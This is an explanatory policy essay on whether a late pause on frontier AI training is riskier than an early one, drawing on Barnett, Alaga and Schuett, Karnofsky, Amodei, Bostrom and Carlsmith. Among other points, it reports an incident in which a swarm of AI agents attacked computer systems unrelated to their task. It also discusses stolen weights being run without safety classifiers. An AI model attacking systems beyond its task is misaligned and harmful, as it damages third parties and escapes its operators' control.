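# Risks of holding already-dangerous AI models through a late-stage pause

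## What still exists when a pause comes late

A pause on AI development is a halt to the training of more capable AI models, imposed by a law, a treaty or an agreement among companies. Its main purpose is to keep developers from building models more dangerous than those that already exist. If a pause begins only after very capable models exist, those models remain on their developers' computers and sometimes on many other people's. Someone can still steal them, misuse them, improve them or use them to do research. How serious this is, and whether it makes a pause near a danger threshold less safe than an earlier one, depends a good deal on what a trained model physically is and how little it takes to run one.

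### Weights, training and inference

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A large language model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. In training, the developer starts with random weights, feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, compares each of its predictions with the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions, reason at length and refuse some requests. Along the way, the training software saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work.

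Running a trained model, called inference, does not change its weights, and anyone with a copy of the model and enough chips can do it. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

Training a frontier AI model takes far more chips than running it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts training at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. The same model then runs on a single cluster of only a few GPUs.

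Running a model takes far less computation than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N weights on D tokens of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and generating T tokens of output takes about 2NT. Training therefore takes 3D/T times as many operations, whatever the size of the model. If D is 10 trillion, a 1,000-token answer takes about one thirty-billionth of the computation that training took. Developers spread training over a huge number of chips so that it finishes in months rather than centuries. Inference needs only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and produce answers at a tolerable speed.

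A model's weights take up little storage. Barnett puts the top models with public weights at about 1 terabyte, the size of a trillion weights at one byte each. That fits on a portable drive, or in the memory of one server with eight AI chips that hold about 200 gigabytes each. Developers mostly keep the size of their private models secret, and these may be larger, but even a model ten times as large would fit in the memory of around fifty such chips.

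A ban on training leaves the chips available for other uses. A developer that stops a training run on 10,000 chips could use them for inference instead. At eight chips per copy, it could run 1,250 additional copies of its best existing model (12,500 if the run used 100,000 chips), and each copy can handle many requests at once. Whether a developer would do this depends on demand and on the terms of the pause, but a ban that covers only training would not prevent it.

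Many recent models improve their answers by working through long chains of intermediate steps, which uses more computing power at inference. Barnett notes that the sharp divide between training and inference is a feature of how AI is currently built and may become less clear. If a dangerous task needed a very large amount of inference, only big clusters could perform it, and governments can find and watch big clusters more easily.

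### How many copies there are, and who holds them

By the time a pause begins, a developer holds many copies of a model's weights. Barnett describes ordinary training as running many instances of the weights on different hardware and saving numerous checkpoints, so copies are on many chips and disks before anyone outside the company has used the model. Serving the model to customers creates more copies.

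Developers also make variants with different safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the weights. System-level safeguards are separate programs, usually called classifiers, that inspect requests and replies and block some of them. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of one underlying checkpoint, including an unreleased version with no biological safeguards at either level. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout.

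The public may only ever use the safeguarded version of a model, while the developer's servers also hold versions with the same abilities and fewer safeguards. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

With a closed release, the developer keeps the weights and sells access through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for abuse, tighten the filters, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. With an open-weight release, anyone may download the weights, and the developer cannot call them back. Sharing weights with a limited group falls between the two. Barnett argues that authorities might be able to step in before the weights spread further, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

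### What a pause forbids and what it permits

The danger threshold is the level of capability at which a model could cause catastrophic harm or seriously help someone cause it. There is no agreed way to measure it. Barnett uses a broad definition, under which a model is "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. This includes a model that can automate AI research, even if it could never help anyone make a weapon, because it could drive progress towards more dangerous models through inference alone.

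An early pause is a halt on frontier training that starts before any model has passed the threshold. A late pause starts when at least one model has passed it or is close to it. Either kind can be broad or narrow in scope. The narrowest is a training-only moratorium, which forbids new frontier training but lets existing models stay in use. Here, an existing dangerous model means a model past the threshold that a developer trained before the pause began.

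| Type of pause | New frontier training | Use of existing models | Models past or close to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, training-only | Forbidden | Permitted | None |
| Late, training-only | Forbidden | Permitted | At least one, still in service |
| Late, with controls on use | Forbidden | Permitted only under monitoring, or only for approved models | At least one, locked away or in restricted service |

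Barnett analyses a regime that is an early pause in this sense. It builds on an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that makes dangerous models cheaper to train, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing AI systems. Barnett allows this on the explicit assumption that those systems are not catastrophically dangerous. Continued use makes the pause much less disruptive, since businesses and the public keep the tools they rely on.

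Without that assumption, the same regime has to do much more. Inspectors would need to detect forbidden uses, such as work on biological weapons or AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models. They would also have to find and monitor small clusters, since these are enough to run a dangerous model. Barnett thinks this could be prohibitively difficult. Deleting the models is not an easy solution either, because a developer that had erased every copy might be unable to prove it to a rival state.

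A training-only moratorium may therefore be a fairly complete policy if it comes early. If it comes late, it restricts training runs that need 10,000 chips, but people can still use eight chips to run dangerous models that already exist.

### Models past their developers' own thresholds

A pause that began in December 2026 would probably be late, judging by what developers have declared about their own models. Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Developers typically announce a new model's status under their framework in a document called a system card.

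OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and the more serious Critical. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and assessed both in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It rated both Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI had already applied the High rating in biology and chemistry to an earlier product in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025).

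Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for the synthesis of existing weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because its failures limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic reached the same judgement about Claude Opus 5 in July. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic was less sure. It kept the model below CB-2 but thought that, without safeguards, the model could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift, meaning more success at a harmful task than they would have had with the help already available.

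| Model | Date | Developer's declaration | Named source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Critical for cybersecurity; High for biology and chemistry; High for AI self-improvement | EconoTimes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Critical for cybersecurity; High for biology and chemistry; below High for AI self-improvement | EconoTimes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Anthropic |
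| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High for biology and chemistry | OpenAI |

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again explains the arrangement for the newest version: Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Both have the same weights, so the abilities a customer can use depend on which one they can access.

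These declarations are weaker evidence than they may look. Companies often treat a model as past a threshold only because they could not show that it falls short. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. The thresholds also differ between companies, and none is identical to the danger threshold defined above.

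In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces some of the evidence behind one such decision, from an exercise in which teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios. In the scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a model reaching that level.

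Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's judgment about how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic wrote in September that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. Mowshowitz reports that in November the evaluation group METR estimated a speed-up inside the company of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. For a pause, the AI research threshold may matter as much as the biological one, because Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes models that can substantially help to build a dangerous model.

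Models already in service have been rated Critical for cybersecurity, which strongly suggests that at least one is close to the danger threshold. A late pause requires no more than that, though the evidence does not settle whether any model has already crossed the threshold.

### The hazards

A pause on training leaves five hazards in place:

- Outsiders may steal the weights of an existing dangerous model, or insiders may leak them, and the new holders can then run it without the developer's filters.
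- Customers may misuse a model that stays in service, by getting past its safeguards or by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking requests.
- Developers and users may make an existing model more capable with further tuning, better tools or more computing power at inference, without any new large training run.
- A developer may publish the weights of a model that has reached dangerous abilities, after which no authority can withdraw it.
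- Non-participants, meaning states, companies or groups that go on developing AI while others pause, may reach the same abilities by themselves, openly or in secret.

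## Arguments for pausing early and for pausing near a threshold

How much these hazards count against a late pause depends on whether the alternative is an early pause or no pause at all. People who argue about timing often switch between these alternatives, and an argument that is strong in one comparison can be very weak in the other.

### Two comparisons

If the alternative to a late pause is an early one, all the harm that dangerous models do during the late pause counts against pausing late, because those models would not exist if the early pause had held.

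If the alternative is no pause, most of that harm shouldn't be counted against the pause, because the models would exist and thieves and criminals would go after them either way. The pause prevents newer models, which would probably be more dangerous. It may also make existing models more or less dangerous. Developers might use idle training chips for inference, and a stolen model might stay at the frontier for years rather than months. But developers might also move staff from building models to securing them, and the terms of the pause might restrict what customers can do.

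As an example with invented numbers, suppose that if development continues, existing dangerous models have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years, and models trained later would add 10 percentage points. Suppose also that a pause would raise the risk from existing models from 4% to 5%.

| Policy | Risk from existing dangerous models | Risk from newer models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
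| Early pause | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Late pause | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| No pause | 4% | 10% | 14% |

Here the late pause is 5 percentage points worse than the early one and 9 points better than none. If the existing models posed a much higher risk, say 20% without a pause and 21% with one, the late pause would be 21 points worse than the early one and still 9 points better than none.

The zeros in the first row are optimistic because they depend on an early pause holding everywhere for the full ten years. If a non-participant would train a dangerous model at the end of year five despite the pause, pausing early keeps the world free of dangerous models for only the first five years. The table also leaves out the benefits of more capable models, including any safety research that only such models make possible, which is the main argument for waiting.

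### The case for pausing early

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of models that can run and copy themselves without human help; continued algorithmic progress; new methods of building AI, including heavier use of inference |
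| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small clusters; failure of restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subversion of the monitoring built into chips; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

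Three of the five political obstacles are in the bottom row, which is a little surprising, since people who think a pause cannot happen usually cite politics. A government that refuses inspections this year may accept them next year, but nobody can yet prove to a rival state that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett also marks which developments can cause which others. Eight can lead directly to someone training a dangerous model, which can then lead to its release. A late pause begins when something in the top row has happened or is about to happen.

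Barnett argues against waiting to pause until the danger is close, because no one can tell when the point of no return is near. Developers do not know what a model will be able to do before they train it, and they have no reliable way to measure whether a finished model could drive dangerous AI research by itself. He concludes that governments should act before the signals are clear. However, he recommends steps that would keep a halt possible, not a halt itself. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, follow AI capabilities and talk to rival states.

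The ratings are one researcher's judgement, without probabilities, and they concern governments' power to restrain AI rather than the harm AI would do. One entry in the top row, algorithmic progress, is a problem for anyone who wants an early pause. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, and it would continue under a pause that covered only large training runs. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At a factor of 3, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years. At a factor of 60, a single chip would be enough. An early pause would therefore work only for a limited time unless it also restricted research, which is why the agreement Barnett analyses restricts both large training runs and research.

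Barnett's argument for pausing early rather than late does not depend on precise forecasts, only on the claim that the hazard is permanent. It gives no reason to keep training instead of pausing late, because if one dangerous model already exists, training a second would create another set of weights that nobody can recall.

A different worry is that a model can cross the threshold after its training has finished. Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re Not Ready*, written while he was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that if a model's weights were stolen and spread widely, it would be hard to rule out its becoming more dangerous later. The reason is post-training enhancement, meaning a gain in what an existing model can do that needs no new large training run. He concluded that training models even slightly bigger than the best of 2023 added to the risk. (He disclosed that he is married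 to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

If Karnofsky is right, an early pause can turn into a late one without any further training. If enhancements could eventually make a model as capable as one trained with ten times the computing power, an early pause would have to start much sooner than it seems, while the best model's training compute was still at least a factor of ten below the threshold.

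His argument also bears on whether to pause at all, because a badly designed pause could make the enhancement problem worse. If a ban covers only large training runs, developers can put their effort into enhancements and better algorithms. Karnofsky feared that progress after such a ban ended might be much faster than if there had been no ban. If everyone had shared his views, he would have had the whole world pause in 2023, with limits on hardware and algorithms too. He had low confidence in his views on partial pauses. He thought a US law against training runs beyond the state of the art would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on enhancement, but an executive order that the next president would probably overturn seemed bad to him.

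Another reason to start early is that laws and treaties take time, and models keep improving during the negotiations. If an agreement takes two years, governments that want to stop at the threshold must begin two years before they reach it, without knowing where it is. The US government has moved faster at home, using export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. But that order only interrupted the use of one company's models, and both were back in service on 1 July. An agreement with China, including inspections that each side trusts, would presumably take far longer.

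Advocates of an early pause also expect it to make later pauses easier by establishing systems for inspection and weakening the belief that no one can stop AI development. But an early pause could also make later ones harder. Karnofsky worried that people would come to think the advocates of a pause had raised a false alarm, and restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic arguably left many people less willing to accept such measures again. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. The benefit of practice is a reason to prefer an early pause to a late one, but also a late pause to none.

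Enforcing a pause gets harder as models improve at research. Barnett notes that few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. If a model can do their work, one person with a copy and some chips may be able to do what used to take a team, without the recruitment that inspectors could have noticed. The same model could help with safety research, but it may well help more with capabilities research, because capability gains are easier to measure and AI tends to do best at tasks with measurable results. These are reasons to prefer an early pause to a late one, but much weaker reasons to prefer no pause to a late one, since secret groups could use the model in either case. Barnett also expects dependence on AI to make a late pause harder to agree, although job losses could make agreement easier by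 turning the public against AI.

### The case for waiting until a threshold

The main alternative to an early pause is a conditional pause, in which developers agree in advance to stop when a model does well enough on tests of dangerous abilities. For example, they might agree to stop when a model completes 80% of the steps needed to copy itself onto new computers and keep running there.

Pausing near a threshold has some political advantages. Many people who would oppose a ban on today's models can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous one, and no company has to give up anything it is already doing. Evidence of danger should also become clearer as models improve, so a pause that starts later might have more support and last longer. Meanwhile, developers and governments learn from how people use and misuse AI. If an early pause is politically infeasible, the hazard it would have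 avoided is not an argument against a late pause, which should be compared only with no pause.

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out how a conditional pause might operate. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
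3. The other developers are told, and they stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety standard, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

In "Coordinated Pausing", Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get AI developers to pause together when a model shows dangerous capabilities: voluntary pauses under public pressure, contracts between developers, a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. They think the law should eventually require these pauses, and see a shared auditor as a promising compromise until then. Antitrust law is an obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to stop work may count as an illegal restraint of trade. Having an auditor pass on warnings about dangerous models might reduce that problem.

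The danger from existing models depends largely on what the developer does during the pause. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the developer would withhold the dangerous model from the public, restrict access to similar models already in use, and strengthen its defences against leaks and theft, perhaps to a military standard. A late pause on these terms could leave existing models less dangerous than they would be without a pause. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that no one can restrict access to a model whose weights are already public, and that a model that fails the tests may be so dangerous that stopping its training is not enough. They also say that the benefits they expect are plausible but unproven, since nobody had tried such a scheme.

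A conditional pause is hard to time because testers can only test a model that someone has already trained. If the trigger is the danger threshold, the pause will always be late. A lower trigger leaves a margin, and testing checkpoints during training helps catch a model before it goes far past the trigger. With a large enough margin, a conditional pause is an early pause. The margin needed depends on how much models can improve between tests, how much enhancement can add afterwards, and how often the tests miss an ability. Mowshowitz doubts that current biology tests would give advance warning, which is a reason to want a wide margin.

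Developers also might not stop when a trigger is met. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that the leading companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Yet OpenAI released its two GPT-6.2 models despite rating both Critical, its top level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not signed up to this scheme and relies on safeguards to manage the risk. But if a company's own top rating does not stop it from releasing a model, a rival would probably be even less likely to stop training because of that rating.

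In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one, would have been wasted (Amodei, 2026). The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment (whether a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal. He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave developers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment.

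Amodei is probably right that a month of alignment research achieves more with better models. This seems a strong argument for slowing down now rather than continuing at full speed, and theft and misuse hardly affect it because models could be stolen or misused either way. To show that waiting was better than pausing in 2023, he would also have to show that the gain from better research outweighs the whole hazard from the models that now exist. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith have tried to calculate this trade-off.

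An early pause might not have wasted that time, either. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the models of the day, which is close to the opposite of Amodei's view. He also thought that adequate information security could take years to build. Improving security, developing inspections and drafting laws do not require a better model to experiment on. If developers had spent 2023 and 2024 securing their computers, the weights they trained afterwards would have been harder to steal.

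Much of this disagreement depends on whether the time available for pausing is fixed. A company or country that pauses alone can stop only for as long as its lead over its rivals lasts. If the lead is a year, it makes sense to save that year for when research is most productive. Under a broad international agreement, the lead matters much less, and an early pause need not rule out better models permanently. Karnofsky imagined a series of small steps up in scale, each followed by another pause, that might go on for decades. Researchers would get more capable models to study, but only after showing that each step carried negligible risk of catastrophe.

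### Pausing as soon as possible in late 2026

It is probably too late for an early pause, so the remaining options are a late pause, an even later one, or none. The case for pausing early still partly applies, because each new generation of models adds more weights that would have to be protected during a later pause.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving developers time to make each model safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. He does not want training to stop. He has two main reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, largely because it helps build its successors. The second is what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's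 computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Some critics doubt that Amodei is the right person to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal. A leading company may gain from a slowdown that holds its rivals in place. Alaga and Schuett had similarly warned that a leader might dishonestly trigger a pause under their own scheme to delay competitors. This concern is a good reason to want outside verification, but it has little bearing on whether slowing down would reduce the risk.

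Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that slowing down is not enough. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 is not enough if the driver cannot see the edge, and he thinks Amodei's concrete commitments amount to slowing to 85. The analogy fits Barnett's point about unseen points of no return, but it fits existing models less well, because a parked car is safe, while a developer that has stopped training must still guard its weights.

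The forecasting group AI Futures Project wants to pause first and negotiate afterwards. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders were determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

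This reflects a disagreement about how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes to do a lot with a year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by one country could not be enough. He also estimates how long Anthropic's new measures would delay dangerous capabilities. A six-week delay in training its next model would postpone them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In Lifland's model, doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

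## Mathematical models of how long to wait

The longer developers wait before launching a more advanced AI, the more time researchers have to make it safe. But in the meantime people keep dying of other causes, and another catastrophe may come first. Several writers have put this trade-off into equations. Adding one term, for the danger from AI models that already exist, would let these equations compare early pauses with late ones, which the writers did not set out to do.

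### When to stop waiting

The simplest version is *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, and superintelligence is AI far beyond that. Suppose humanity faces a yearly chance h of extinction from things like nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Launching a superintelligence carries a one-off chance p of catastrophe, which falls as safety research advances, and a successful launch removes h for good. If the launch happens at time T, the chance that humanity comes through is

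e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T))

Waiting lowers the launch risk, p, but lengthens exposure to the background risk, h per year. It is worthwhile as long as p falls each year by more than h × (1 − p), which is roughly h when p is small. If h is 0.1% a year and p falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best time to launch is when p has fallen to about 1%.

### Bostrom's two phases

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, which he models as a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching immediately is better for them than never launching unless the chance of killing everyone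 is above about 97%.

If waiting is also an option, much lower risks can justify a delay. In the simplest version, the best wait is

(1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − m′)]

where p is the launch risk today, r the rate at which it falls, and m and m′ the death rates before and after launch. If p falls by 10% of its value each year, the best wait is 8 months from a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50%.

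A fuller version splits the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and large-scale deployment. In Phase 1 researchers can study only forerunners of AGI, so Bostrom assumes they remove only 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year. In Phase 2 they can examine and adjust the system itself and use its abilities in their work, so progress jumps, then slows as the easier problems run out. The last column below applies these rates to a launch risk of 20%.

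| Subphase of the pause | Length | Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | 8.1% (6.2%) |
| 2d | No end | 2% | Falls slowly |

The first 1.3 years remove nearly half the risk, while the next five years, at the slower rate, remove little more than two percentage points. These rates are guesses, and the case for pausing late rather than early depends heavily on them.

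Bostrom then looks for the best pause length. He discounts the future at 3% a year, treats a year of life after AGI as twice as good as a year now, and assumes some risk aversion. The table shows two of the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, each with the normal death rate and with a death rate that doubles when the pause begins.

| Launch risk today | AGI ready now | AGI ready now, death rate doubles | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 5 years, death rate doubles |
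|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No pause | No pause | No pause | No pause |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 3.6 months | No pause |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 9.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 5.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 5.6 years | 5.7 years | 1.3 years |

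The same lengths keep recurring because 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years are the points at which one subphase ends and progress slows.

Of these calculations, the one that doubles the death rate comes closest to representing the hazard from existing dangerous models. Bostrom suggests that near-AGI systems could spread the ability to make bioweapons, allow huge swarms of autonomous drones or help to set off a major war. If mortality changes sharply around that time, he thinks it is more likely to rise than fall. Doubling it would mean about 200 million extra deaths a year, yet he describes the effect on the best length of pause as fairly modest. Part of the reason is that the losses from delay are already large in his model. Mortality and discounting together account for losses of 5.5% a year before the doubling and 8% after it.

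Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire, including by prolonging exposure to the dangers of AI that developers have already built, which more advanced AI might have helped to reduce. In his model, a successful launch ends this danger, so the danger is a reason for a shorter pause but not for pausing before AGI is reached. When he also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1, the period before AGI, the best plan is often to skip it. With a launch risk of 20% and AGI five years away, that means getting to AGI at once and then pausing for 1.3 years. In the five-year scenario, speeding up brings the best launch date forward unless the launch risk is 80% or more.

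### Carlsmith's condition for further delay

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, uses similar logic and favours longer delays. He puts the average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die annually. For civilisation as a whole, he uses a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe not caused by AI, or about 10% a century, rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%.

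Carlsmith argues that even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely, another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the launch risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The low end applies to someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, and the high end to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. He thinks researchers could quite easily achieve reductions of that size for some years, though maybe not for decades.

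Carlsmith considers the 2.5% death rate much too high, though he has not fully traced why the two figures differ. They probably differ because Bostrom gives everyone the same risk of death every year. But most people die old, so a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths than his average implies.

Replacing 2.5% with 0.75% in the formula above lengthens the justified wait from 8 months to about 11 years, for a launch risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year. Eleven years is somewhat too high, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The fuller version would also justify a shorter wait, because of its discount rate and its better life after AGI. Still, a good part of the urgency in these results comes from one simplification about when people die.

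Carlsmith also considers what happens if the background risk changes during the delay. The case for waiting gets stronger if AI tools short of superintelligence make the world safer, and weaker if the world becomes more dangerous. His example of rising danger is biology, where AI may spread the ability to cause a catastrophe faster than defences improve. He calls this one argument for pausing earlier, if there is to be a pause. His biggest doubt about delays of several years is that such risks could rise a lot, although he guesses that the first gains from alignment research would still outweigh the increase.

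### An early and a late pause compared

This example uses invented figures, expressed in percentage points of existential risk, and ignores the small correction for 1 − p. Waiting another year lowers total existential risk if the launch risk falls by more over that year than the background hazard plus the hazard from existing dangerous models.

Suppose an early pause cuts the launch risk by 1 point a year, while a background hazard adds 0.1 points a year. A late pause cuts the launch risk by 3 points in the first year, because researchers then have the real system, and by 1 point a year after that. But during a late pause, existing dangerous models add another 1 point a year, which brings the total hazard to 1.1 points a year.

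| | Fall in launch risk | Hazard | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pause, every year | 3 points over 3 years (1 a year) | 0.1 a year | +0.9 a year |
| Late pause, first year | 3 | 1.1 | +1.9 |
| Late pause, each later year | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The late pause does better in the first year but loses some of its gain in the second. After two years both pauses total 1.8 points, and after three the early pause leads by 2.7 to 1.7. On these numbers, a late pause should end after a year, while an early one could continue for as long as safety research kept up its pace.

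The late pause has a one-time advantage of 2 points over an early pause of the same length, but it adds hazard every year. It is better only if the added hazard totals less than 2 points over the whole pause. The table shows the total net gain for different sizes of hazard.

| Added hazard per year | 1-year pause | 2-year pause | 5-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (early pause) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
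| 0.1 (late pause) | 2.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.4 (late pause) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 (late pause) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 (late pause) | 0.9 | −0.2 | −3.5 |
| 3 (late pause) | −0.1 | −2.2 | −8.5 |

A one-year late pause loses its advantage when the added hazard reaches 2 points a year. The threshold is 1 point a year for a two-year pause and 0.4 for a five-year pause. Above 2.9 points, even the first year of a late pause does more harm than good. If the hazard instead began at 0.2 points and grew by 0.2 each year as more copies leaked, the late pause would lose its advantage after four years.

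An added hazard of 1 point a year would be ten times the figure Carlsmith uses for all existential risks not caused by AI. Even very deadly misuse would mostly add less than that. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would kill about 1.25% of the population, so a 10% yearly chance of one would add about 0.13 points to the average person's yearly risk of death, and less to the risk of extinction. The hazard could be much larger if thieves used a stolen model to build an unsafe superintelligence. Nobody has measured the hazard, and tests of misuse measure how much help a model gives, not how often a catastrophe would follow. For a pause of a year or two, the hazard seems likely to be below the level at which the result flips. For a ten-year pause, that level is only 0.2 points a year, and a hazard that high is much more plausible.

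The late pause's advantage also depends on how risky a launch would be. With the rates Bostrom assumes, a launch risk of 7% falls by about 3 percentage points in the first year of the pause and by about half a point in the second. A launch risk of 20% falls by 8.6 points in the first year, compared with 1 point for a year of Phase 1 at the slower rate. At that launch risk, a one-year late pause would be the worse choice only if the added hazard exceeded 7 points.

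However, the burst of progress comes only if the pause starts once researchers have the system that matters, and AI may become dangerous well before then. A pause that began in between would carry the added hazard but bring only the slower progress of Phase 1, so in the example it would lose 0.1 points a year from the start. This could be true of a pause in late 2026 if current models are worth stealing but too different from AGI to teach researchers much about it. Amodei thinks they can teach a great deal, so he would presumably expect faster progress.

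Governments can also combine the two kinds of pause. In the example, one early year followed by one late year gains 2.8 points, compared with 1.8 for two years of either kind. The burst of progress comes from access to the new system, so a late pause still produces it after an early one. However, an early pause might make people less willing to pause again.

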